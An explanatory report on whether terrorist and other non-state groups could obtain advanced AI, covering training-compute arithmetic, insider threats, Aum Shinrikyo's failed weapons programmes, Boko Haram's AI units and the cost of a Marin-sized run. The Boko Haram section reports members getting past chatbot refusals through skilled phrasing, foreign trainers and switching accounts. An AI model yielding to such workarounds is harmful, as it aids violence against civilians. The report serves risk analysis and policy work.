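# Could terrorists and other non-state groups obtain advanced AI? Computing requirements and insider access

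## What access to advanced AI means and what it takes

Advanced AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come from a small number of companies that run them in very large data centres. A non-state actor is any group or person not acting for a government, such as a terrorist organisation, criminal network, sect, company or hobbyist. Whether such groups could obtain advanced AI depends heavily on how much hardware it takes. If it takes a data centre costing billions of dollars, few groups can obtain it and governments can monitor those few, but many can if a small system is enough. Access also depends on insiders, because an employee who copies a finished model may give a small group something it could never have built.

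"Advanced" AI can mean AI with a fixed level of ability, such as what the best model of 2024 could do, or it can mean the frontier, the most capable models in existence at a given date. A group that reaches the 2024 level in 2026 may still be far from the frontier.

### Training, inference and the arithmetic of both

Today's models are neural networks. Each contains a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, a costly process in which they feed the network enormous amounts of data, mostly text cut into short pieces called tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Inference means using the finished model to get answers or actions. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file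 for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access.

"Compute" means the processing work that training and inference require, and also the chips that do it. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Many kinds of chip are in use, so analysts usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

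A simple rule gives the size of a training run:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about four. For models that use only part of their network for any given token, the rule applies only to the active parameters.

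Under the rule, training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2×10¹⁰, or 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak. At 40 percent, a single H100 would finish in about three and a half days. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first known model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chip about 8,000 years. A hundred thousand H100s would take a month, and they would cost $3.4 billion at the release price.

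Inference takes far less computation than training because it needs only the forward pass. A 1,000-token answer from the small model takes about 2×10¹² operations, so training the model took as many operations as generating 60 million such answers. Memory is often the tighter limit. At one byte per parameter, the small model fits on a laptop, while a model with a trillion parameters would need thirteen 80-gigabyte H100s just to store its parameters, and more memory to run. Thirteen H100s would be a major purchase for an individual, but a data centre holds far more.

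### Four routes

A group can train its own model, run one with published weights, use someone else's model or computers, or obtain weights or knowledge that a developer keeps secret. These options differ greatly in what they require.

| Route | Chips | Money | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | A large team of researchers and engineers | Weeks or months for the run, plus the experiments before it |
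| Run published weights | One graphics card for a small model, one or more servers for the largest | From about a thousand dollars to several hundred thousand | Ordinary system administration | Hours or days |
| Use another party's model | None | A subscription or a fee per use | Very little | Minutes |
| Obtain secret weights | As for published weights of the same size | Unpredictable | Enough to run an unfamiliar system without its makers' help | Unpredictable |

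The training figures come from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts. They are for building a leading model from scratch, and a group with lower ambitions could spend much less. Frontier developers, however, also need computing power beyond the final training run. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (plausible range 1.3 to 2.2 million) for research and customers combined. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in that dataset, was using about 600,000. The five together account for about 6 million, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative world total at more than 15 million.

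OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of this hardware. A group therefore does not strictly need its own data centre to train a large model, but it does need the money and a provider willing to rent to it. These companies are also non-state actors, but unlike a terrorist organisation, they can openly sign contracts, raise capital and advertise for engineers.

A group that uses published weights can skip training, which the developer has already paid for. It gives up some capability, though Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. It gains privacy because the model runs on its own machines, where the developer can neither monitor the use nor withdraw the file. Safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are also easier to remove once a user holds the weights.

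A group that pays for a hosted model can use some of the best models on the market with no hardware of its own and very little skill, but the provider sees its requests and can refuse them or close the account. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, stress that this continuing control is the main difference between selling access and releasing weights. A group that rents bare chips from a cloud company, or breaks into another customer's account, escapes some of this control because it chooses which model to run.

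Secret weights would give a group both frontier capability and privacy, which makes them a target for theft. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Pilz and colleagues list "major terrorist groups" alongside competitors and states as parties that might try, but they give no example. A group that learned secret training methods instead would still have to train a model, though it would get more out of each chip. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Since then, Pilz and colleagues observe, efficiency improvements have spread mainly through staff who change employers.

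### Money, skill and aim

Pilz and colleagues sort actors by how much they spend on compute: large investors who push the frontier, secondary actors such as companies with moderate budgets, and compute-limited actors such as individuals and academics. This classification works for describing a market, but it is too coarse for assessing who might do harm with a model, because two groups with the same budget can differ completely in what they know and want.

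An armed group may have money from taxes and ransoms, but it recruits mainly fighters and cannot openly buy servers. A criminal network can hire skilled people as needed, but it wants profit, and a fraudster whose rented chatbot already writes convincing messages has little reason to train a model. Sects and small private circles sometimes include scientifically trained members with savings, and a few have wanted to cause mass casualties. Hobbyists and volunteer collectives often have considerable skill, little money and no hostile aim, but they matter here because others can use the work they publish. Companies have the money and the skill, but they also have owners, customers and assets that a court can reach.

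The worrying case is a group that has money, skill and the will to cause harm. People with plenty of money and skill usually have something to lose, which makes such groups rarer but does not rule them out.

### Insiders

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes former staff. Insiders at an AI developer include employees, as well as contractors who test models or prepare data. They also include people at cloud companies and data centres, because when a developer rents its computers, technicians it did not hire may look after the machines that hold its models' weights. Suppliers of hardware, software and maintenance may have some access too.

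The nuclear industry has thought about insider threats for longer than the AI industry has. The IAEA's *Preventive and protective measures against insider threats* (2020), guidance from the UN's nuclear agency, attributes an insider's advantage to access, authority and knowledge, and warns that one of them can be enough. For example, a headquarters manager who rarely enters a plant might still issue a false delivery order. An inventory can reveal a theft of nuclear material because the material is gone, but it can't reveal that a file was copied, because the original is still there.

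The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge and ego as motives for willing insiders. Coerced insiders act because somebody is blackmailing or threatening them. Careless insiders don't intend to help anyone, but they ignore a security rule or an outsider deceives them. A terrorist group must share a cause with a willing insider or offer more than that person's salary, find leverage over a coerced one, or have the technical skill to exploit a careless one's mistake. CISA notes that when insiders work with outsiders, the outsiders are often cybercriminals who recruited them.

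The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that an insider with legitimate access doesn't need the elaborate intrusion that an outsider would. How much compute the group still needs depends on what the insider does. If the insider copies a model's weights, the group doesn't have to train a model but must still find chips for inference. Technical secrets reduce the compute needed for training, but the group still has to do the training itself. An insider can also misuse a model on the developer's own systems, a danger that *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists beside theft. The group then needs no hardware because the model runs on the developer's chips, but this lasts only until somebody notices.

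### Three views of the hardware barrier

The most reassuring view is that compute is a lasting barrier. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the main argument for it. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects. A large cluster draws a lot of power and is hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, chips can be counted, and a few firms dominate key steps of production. This gives governments a way to restrict dangerous groups' access to AI. The paper lists algorithmic progress among the barrier's limits, along with narrow models that need little compute but could be dangerous. Pilz and colleagues put the training of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, at 10²⁰ FLOP, about the same as the small example above. The argument is also much stronger for training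 than for inference, and weakest for published weights, because someone else has already paid for the training.

Another view is that the need for compute only delays access. The cost of a fixed capability falls as chips and algorithms improve, so more actors can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements give the largest spenders better models, so the leaders tend to stay ahead while everyone else reaches the leaders' earlier level. Whether a delay is enough protection depends on the danger. It may be enough if the leaders' better models can find and repair software flaws before weaker models exploit them. In biology, however, a moderately capable model might help somebody design a toxic agent for which a much better model cannot quickly find a cure, so the leaders' advantage would not offset the danger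 from the weaker model's absolute level of capability.

The remaining view is that hardware was never the main obstacle for such groups. They lack engineers, discipline, secrecy and materials, none of which a free data centre would supply. Pilz and colleagues concede part of this, noting in a footnote that large-scale training is a hard engineering problem and that access to compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model. If this view is right, groups that could already run capable published models should mostly fail to do much with them.

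AI may itself supply the expertise that a group lacks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This falls far short of showing that a novice would succeed, but it does make a group's lack of skill a less dependable protection than it was. Earlier groups had to find experts among their own members, so their failures may be an imperfect guide to what later groups can do.

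## Aum Shinrikyo and Boko Haram: what armed groups have done with advanced technology

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists, which most violent groups lack, as well as money, land and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. Its weapons programmes show how far a private group can get with a hard technical project when it has enough money, though AI played no part in its plans. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account in *Aum Shinrikyo*, for which they interviewed senior members, some of them on death row.

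### A rich sect with its own scientists

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga studio in 1984. Followers who became monks or nuns gave it everything they owned. In 1989 the Tokyo government recognised it as a religious corporation, which brought tax advantages and some protection from state interference. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

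*Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) reports that one of the sect's leaders put its net worth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion. The money came from donations, courses that cost believers up to tens of thousands of dollars, a restaurant chain, illegal drugs and extortion. Aum also assembled computers from Taiwanese parts and sold them in its own shop in Tokyo, and a business like that gives a group an innocent reason to order a lot of electronics.

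The $1.5 billion figure is one insider's estimate, and Aum's spending on individual projects is a firmer guide to what it could spend. Aum spent about $7 million on the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Asahara won 1,783 votes. Olson reports up to $12 million in payoffs to well-placed Russians. The sect's nerve gas factory cost about $30 million, according to a United Nations estimate that Danzig and colleagues cite.

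Aum's entire fortune might have bought enough chips to reach the AI frontier of early 2025, but the budget of its factory would have fallen far short. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the factory's $30 million would buy about 880 chips. The whole $1.5 billion would buy about 44,000, if Aum could have turned every building and restaurant into cash. At 40 percent of peak speed, 44,000 H100s would take a little over two months to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that Grok-3 was the first to pass. The 880 chips would need about nine years. These estimates ignore inflation and the cost of electricity and buildings.

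The people who ran the weapons programmes had scientific or medical training. Hideo Murai, who led the scientific work, had a physics degree and had done research at Kobe Steel. Seiichi Endo, who was in charge of biology, had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University. Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a physician. Fumihiro Joyu, who later ran the Russian branch, had specialised in artificial intelligence as an engineer in the Japanese space programme, according to Olson, but he left the space agency after a month.

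Aum bought land and chemicals through front companies, and its hospital gave it a pretext for buying biological supplies. It also opened a New York office in 1987 to look for high-tech equipment and software, according to Senate investigators' testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*.

### Years of bacteria and no casualties

After the election defeat, Asahara ordered his scientists to produce botulinum toxin, an extremely strong bacterial poison. Endo looked for the bacteria in soil. Ordering them from a laboratory collection would have been easier but might have left a trail. His team then brewed about 450 tonnes of liquid, by Danzig and colleagues' calculation, and in 1990 members sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the imperial palace. Nobody outside the sect noticed. One member slipped into a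 tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning.

That autumn, police arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the sect expected a raid and got rid of its facilities.

In 1992 Endo started again with anthrax, using a livestock vaccine strain that is harmless to healthy people. Joyu and Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that everyone involved knew this and believed Endo had made the strain deadly through genetic engineering. In the summer of 1993 members sprayed it from the roof of their eight-storey building in the Tokyo neighbourhood of Kameido, and residents made 118 complaints about the smell in a single day. Officials collected some of the fluid and refrigerated it.

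Six years later, Takahashi, Keim and colleagues got permission to test the one remaining sample (*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, 2004). All 48 anthrax colonies they analysed matched the vaccine strain. They also telephoned doctors at 39 medical facilities serving the most exposed area, home to about 7,000 people, and found no cases. A dangerous strain would probably have failed too, since the liquid contained far too few spores and the sprayer kept breaking down.

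Aum's biological weapons work failed even though the sect was well equipped. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes a 200-square-metre laboratory with an electron microscope, a machine for making DNA and an extensive scientific library. Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and can't get from a book. At the launch of the study's first edition, Danzig said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Endo's training was in viruses, and he left it unfinished to join the sect.

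The team also couldn't tell whether its product worked. It began mass production without establishing that it had anything dangerous, and when attacks failed, Endo blamed the sprayers. Neither Danzig and colleagues nor the sect's leaders could determine at which step the anthrax work had gone wrong.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes that mass-casualty bioterrorism is considerably harder than many people had claimed. Bleek broadly agrees, but thinks that incompetence contributed to Aum's failure as much as the difficulty of the task did, and that a later group might be more competent, so Aum's failure is a weak basis for judging what other groups could do.

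### Sarin, and the factory that never made any

The chemical programme went better. Tsuchiya worked mostly from published literature and made 10 to 20 grams of sarin, a nerve agent, within about a month in mid-1993. Murai then asked him to make 70 tonnes.

To make that much, Aum built a factory at the foot of Mount Fuji with computerised controls and a staff of about 100. The factory never produced any sarin. Nakagawa blamed the two men in charge, who he thought had no idea how to manage a project of that size and tried to run a laboratory procedure at industrial scale. After further interviews, Danzig and colleagues found that all the sarin Aum used came from laboratories, correcting Olson's 1999 view that the factory had supplied the first deadly attack.

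Aum Shinrikyo needed only laboratory quantities of sarin to kill people. In June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, aiming at three judges hearing a case against the sect. The judges survived, but eight other people died and about 200 were injured. In March 1995 the leaders learned that a police raid was coming and had a new batch made in a couple of days. It was about half as strong as the Matsumoto sarin. Members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital, a few hundred of them probably with serious injuries.

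Danzig and colleagues give several reasons why chemistry was easier for Aum than biology. Written instructions take a trained chemist much further than they take a biologist. Many ingredients have ordinary commercial uses, so a front company can order them without attracting attention. A chemist can also check the strength of a batch within an hour, whereas Endo never had a reliable way to learn from his mistakes.

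Despite its money, Aum could not turn a small success into a large one, partly because of secrecy. The leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which kept it hidden but cut them off from the skills of thousands of other members. Lawsuits and quarrels with neighbours also took up their time. In 1994 the sect tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers. Rank was another problem. Murai ordered a truck for spraying sarin and overruled an engineer who warned that it would catch fire. It caught fire during the attack, and the attackers fled.

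An AI project would share some of these difficulties. A large training run is more like Aum's factory than Tsuchiya's lab work, because it needs many engineers to keep a lot of machinery working at once, and a group that hides its purpose can't easily recruit them. Testing is easier, though, because a developer can measure a model's ability during training, so a team of beginners would at least find out quickly that it was failing.

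The factory offers only limited reassurance, since Nakagawa believed that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. Danzig and colleagues stress the sect's persistence and warn that repeated failures can come before a success. They also found that police pressure harmed the programmes even when investigators were looking for something else. In January 1995, after newspapers reported traces of sarin compounds near the factory, members spent about two months destroying and hiding materials.

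### Boko Haram's AI units

When a European company told Aum that a sprayer would take two months, Asahara told his followers to build their own, and the one they built broke down repeatedly. Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria, by contrast uses AI that other people have already built.

The evidence comes from Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism who has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, in July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both main factions: Islamic State West Africa Province, which is aligned with the Islamic State, and its rival, JAS.

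The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described asking chatbots to identify captured military equipment, find faults in weapons, help with explosive devices, suggest tactics and review attacks that had gone badly. One man recalled sending 200 fighters on an operation and losing 60. He said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense. The tools were easy to use because members could type or speak their questions. "It is like a human robot!" another former member told Juelich, as quoted in ADF Magazine.

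The organisation behind the questions was more surprising than the questions themselves. Both factions set up specialist units to question the chatbots, turn the answers into advice for commanders, and manage accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up. Members of the Islamic State faction described foreign trainers who came to their camps with laptops between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders. Some 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

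The chatbots sometimes refused, but according to the former members, trained users could often get around a refusal, ask the foreign trainers for help or switch to another account. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that it designs its systems to refuse such requests and can disable accounts and block related ones. Anthropic said that it also uses threat intelligence teams to find and disrupt dangerous activity. Neither response fully addresses the problem Juelich describes, of an organised group with several providers to choose from and people abroad to help it. She told the newspaper that strong safeguards at one company do little good if another company doesn't care.

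Her study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. Former members spoke of bigger explosions and better-coordinated attacks, but people recalling events from years earlier can exaggerate, or credit a chatbot with something they had learned from experience. Interviews alone can't establish how much AI contributed. Records of the chatbot conversations would help, and the AI companies are most likely to have them.

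Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places them mainly in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. If the last interviews took place in mid-2025, as France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports, every model in the study was at least a year old when the study appeared. The study does not assess whether the same tricks would work against the latest safeguards, and it cannot show what the group would do with a more capable model. Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the uses they described were all conventional.

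### The Islamic State and others

Most documented uses elsewhere are simpler. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington research institute CSIS, describes several. Islamic State Khorasan, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and neighbouring countries, has reportedly held AI courses for its propagandists since 2023. It released AI-generated fake news bulletins after the March 2024 attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, and that May it used an artificial newsreader to report on an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan. At least one group affiliated with al-Qaeda has reportedly offered workshops on AI propaganda and a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits.

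Individuals have used chatbots as well. Indian investigators allege that the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, a man with links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives. The German broadcaster DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a Finnish school in May 2025 wrote his manifesto with ChatGPT's help. DW also describes extremists splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

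The tools named in these accounts are all commercial products that run on their providers' computers. Several of the companies on Boko Haram's list have also published model weights, but the former members talked about accounts and subscriptions, so they were almost certainly using the hosted versions. The laptops the trainers brought were probably just for getting online. It is less clear what software the Islamic State used for its videos, and some of it may have run on the group's own machines.

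### Experimental or a force multiplier?

Until recently, most experts thought that jihadist groups used AI mainly for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication". Researchers had relied mostly on what groups posted in online forums and Telegram channels, which was bound to include a lot of propaganda because groups keep their planning hidden.

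Byman and Subrahmanian argue that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology because a failed experiment can cost them money, expose them to the police or kill them. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the last decade, and they work well enough. Attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which a chatbot can't fix. Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with less skilled attackers becoming modestly more competent.

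Juelich says that adoption has been faster, more extensive and more systematic than she expected. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that her interviews support his own early findings. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* describes AI as a "force multiplier", meaning it makes a group's existing tactics more efficient without giving it new kinds of weapon. There is also some evidence that chatbots are easy to misuse, though a group would still need much more than a chatbot's answer to carry out an attack. When Tech Against Terrorism gave AI models prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, they refused only 57 percent of the time, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

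The two camps are closer on the size of the effect than they sound. A force multiplier that improves old tactics is roughly what Byman and Subrahmanian predict. Sending 20 well-coordinated fighters instead of 200 is ordinary military advice that a competent officer could have given, but Boko Haram apparently either had no such officer or didn't listen to him.

They differ more on how quickly groups adopt AI and what they use it for. Juelich's evidence on this is hard to dismiss, because Boko Haram has gone beyond experimenting by setting up special units, paying for subscriptions and bringing in foreign trainers. Fear of failure may keep a group away from exotic weapons, but it may also make the group eager for AI's advice. As one former fighter explained, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But a small cell in a European city has nobody to spare for an AI unit, unlike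 Boko Haram, which is a large insurgency with camps and a chain of command.

None of these groups is known to have trained its own model. Byman and Subrahmanian expect terrorists to keep relying overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools. Somebody could train a very small model on a single graphics card without anyone noticing, but it would be far worse than the chatbots that Boko Haram already had. Boko Haram would have more reason to run a model itself if companies became good at blocking its access, but it could download one instead of training it. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, offered 368,944 text-generating models for download on 26 May 2026.

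## Training in a large data centre: the Marin run and the frontier

The best public record of what a small team needs to train a large model comes from Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University in 2024. Unlike most developers, who publish little about how they work, Marin publishes its code, data, plans and failures as it goes. Anyone could follow its largest training run live in the autumn of 2026.

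The model is Marin 535B-A23B. Open Athena, a non-profit, employs the project's ten full-time staff. The foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The announcement gave 1 December as the end date for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but the run finished on 5 November.

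### What the run took

The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them for any given token. It is a "mixture of experts": its layers contain 384 small subnetworks each, and for every token the model picks eight of them, while two more work on every token. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives the plan as 18.75 trillion tokens, so the rule from the first section, applied to the active parameters, yields

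6 × (23×10⁹) × (18.75×10¹²) ≈ 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP.

Huxiu's figure is 2.7×10²⁴. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) puts the finished run at 18 trillion tokens, which lowers the estimate to 2.5×10²⁴. Dial led the model's design, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

The two accounts also differ slightly on the number of chips. Huxiu describes 11 racks of 72, or 792 in all, while Dial counts 768. The chips are GB200s, a newer Nvidia product than the H100. Dial's schedule allowed about 25 days to get everything working, 80 for training and 15 in reserve.

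Over 80 days, each GB200 chip would have averaged about 4.7×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, slightly less than a fifth of its rated speed. That is a little more than an H100 delivers at 40 percent of its peak, although the GB200's rated speed is about two and a half times as high. Splitting a mixture-of-experts model across hundreds of chips wastes a lot of time moving data between them. Dial writes that every week the team asked whether another week of tuning would give a better model by December than starting immediately.

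CoreWeave, the cloud company that hosted the chips, listed four GB200s at $55.08 an hour in December 2026, or $13.77 each. At that price, renting 768 chips would cost about $254,000 a day, which comes to about $20 million for 80 days of training and $30 million for the whole 120-day schedule. Somebody renting this many chips for months would probably pay less, because the list price is for customers who make no long-term commitment.

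The $30 million that Aum Shinrikyo budgeted for its factory would buy 880 H100s, enough to finish Marin's run in 82 days at 40 percent of peak performance. The chips would still need servers, a network, a building and electricity, but judging by money alone, a rich sect could have attempted a run of this size.

Open Athena used runs 300 times smaller to forecast the model's score on Paloma, and published the forecast. Paloma is a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text. Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run was "lining up with our predictions" in early September. To be useful, the model still needs post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools, so its Paloma score before that stage is a poor guide to what a user could do with it.

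Snowball, a smaller Marin model that has been through both stages, is a better guide. It has 67 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active, and its pretraining took about 1.2×10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much as the larger run. In October 2026 it was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, according to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026). Snowball was trained on Google's chips, but at the larger run's cost per operation its pretraining would have cost about $1 million.

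### A frontier run is hundreds of times larger

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so any figure for 2026 is an estimate. Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. According to a 2022 analysis that Pilz and colleagues cite, the compute used in the largest runs had been doubling about every six months since 2010. If that pace has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 10²⁷ FLOP.

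Counting chips leads to a similar estimate. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, was using about 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Half of them, running for three months at 40 percent of peak, would also perform about 10²⁷ operations. Either estimate could be several times too high or too low, and a developer may well use its chips for many medium-sized runs instead of one huge one. At face value, 10²⁷ FLOP is 400 times the computation used in Marin's run.

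At the H100's release price, 300,000 H100s cost $10 billion. If they last four years, one three-month run accounts for perhaps $600 million of that. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double this, for a total of about 400 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt and would need less power.

The company trained Grok-3 at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s in a disused appliance factory. By the same calculation, those first chips needed about 140 megawatts. The company brought in gas turbines to help power the site, and residents and environmental groups campaigned against the exhaust.

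| | Marin 535B | Large frontier run, late 2026 (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Chips | 768 GB200s, about 1,900 H100-equivalents | 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Power | 1 to 2 megawatts | Several hundred megawatts |
| Cost | $20 million to $30 million in rent at list price | $10 billion to buy the chips |
| Staff | Ten people full-time | Hundreds |

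The frontier staff figure comes from Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), which notes that large model releases typically have hundreds of authors. The figure excludes the people who build and run the data centres.

A group with Aum's entire fortune of $1.5 billion could buy 44,000 H100s, but it would need almost two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the frontier would have moved on again by then. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that staying at the frontier becomes two to three and a half times as expensive every year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. A sect or an insurgency has no better prospects than most states, which they conclude can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

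### What money can buy quietly

A group with $30 million could get much of what Marin used without attracting attention. The software and the pretraining data are free to download. Eleven racks take up a small part of a commercial data centre, and the rent includes electricity. A cloud company would see a start-up with venture capital and an ordinary business plan as just another customer. A group under sanctions couldn't rent in its own name, but it could use front companies, as Aum did.

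The ten engineers are harder to get. People who can do this work have well-paid alternatives, and a group would have to convert them to its cause or deceive them for months about the model's purpose. Deception might be easier here than in a nerve gas factory, because a general-purpose model looks the same whoever ordered it. Deception would get harder during post-training, when somebody has to decide what the model should be good at.

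A frontier training run is hard to hide. An order for hundreds of thousands of chips takes up a noticeable share of Nvidia's annual production, and supplying several hundred megawatts requires either negotiating with a utility or installing a field of turbines. These steps could reveal the project before anyone looked for the site from the air. A terrorist group also could not raise $10 billion without investors asking what the money was for.

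So hardware is a strong barrier to training a frontier model at any given time, but a weak one to a run of Marin's size. Over a longer period, the protection it gives depends on how quickly abilities that first required a frontier run can be achieved with a run of Marin's size.

### Two effects of falling costs

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a number of operations, *b* = f_h(*i*), where f_h depends on how much computation the hardware delivers per dollar. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Together they give

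*p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)).

Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and methods get better, so the curve on a graph of performance against investment moves left and up. It moves left because a given level of performance costs less, which is the access effect, and up because a given investment buys better performance, which is the performance effect.

Both effects come from a shift in the same curve, so the biggest spenders stay ahead if everyone has the same methods. In practice their lead can widen, because they have been raising their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret.

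The lead matters less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one has almost no value. Some criminal uses may have a similar ceiling. If a model can already write a scam message that fools the recipient, a model trained with 400 times the compute would do no better with that person.

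Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, such as the accuracy of a model's predictions, from capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly, while a capability may appear suddenly. The cost of reaching a given level of performance can therefore fall steadily for years without anyone knowing which level will bring a dangerous capability.

### How long until a budget is enough

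Suppose a run costs C today and the cost of reaching the same result falls by a factor of *r* every year. After *t* years it costs C/*r*ᵗ. A group with a fixed budget B can afford it when C/*r*ᵗ = B, so

*t* = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(*r*).

If a run costs 100 times the group's budget, the group would have to wait only a few years to afford it. Since ln(100) is about 4.6, the wait is 4.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.2 years, if *r* is 3, and 2 years if *r* is 10. In Marin's case, a model that costs $20 million to train in late 2026 would cost $200,000 in early 2031 at the slower rate and in late 2028 at the faster one.

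The answer depends on *r*, which nobody knows precisely. The historical figures in Pilz and colleagues suggest a value between 3 and 4. The computation per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. In image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives about 3.6. The paper's only example for language models is GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which works out at a factor of 3.2 a year.

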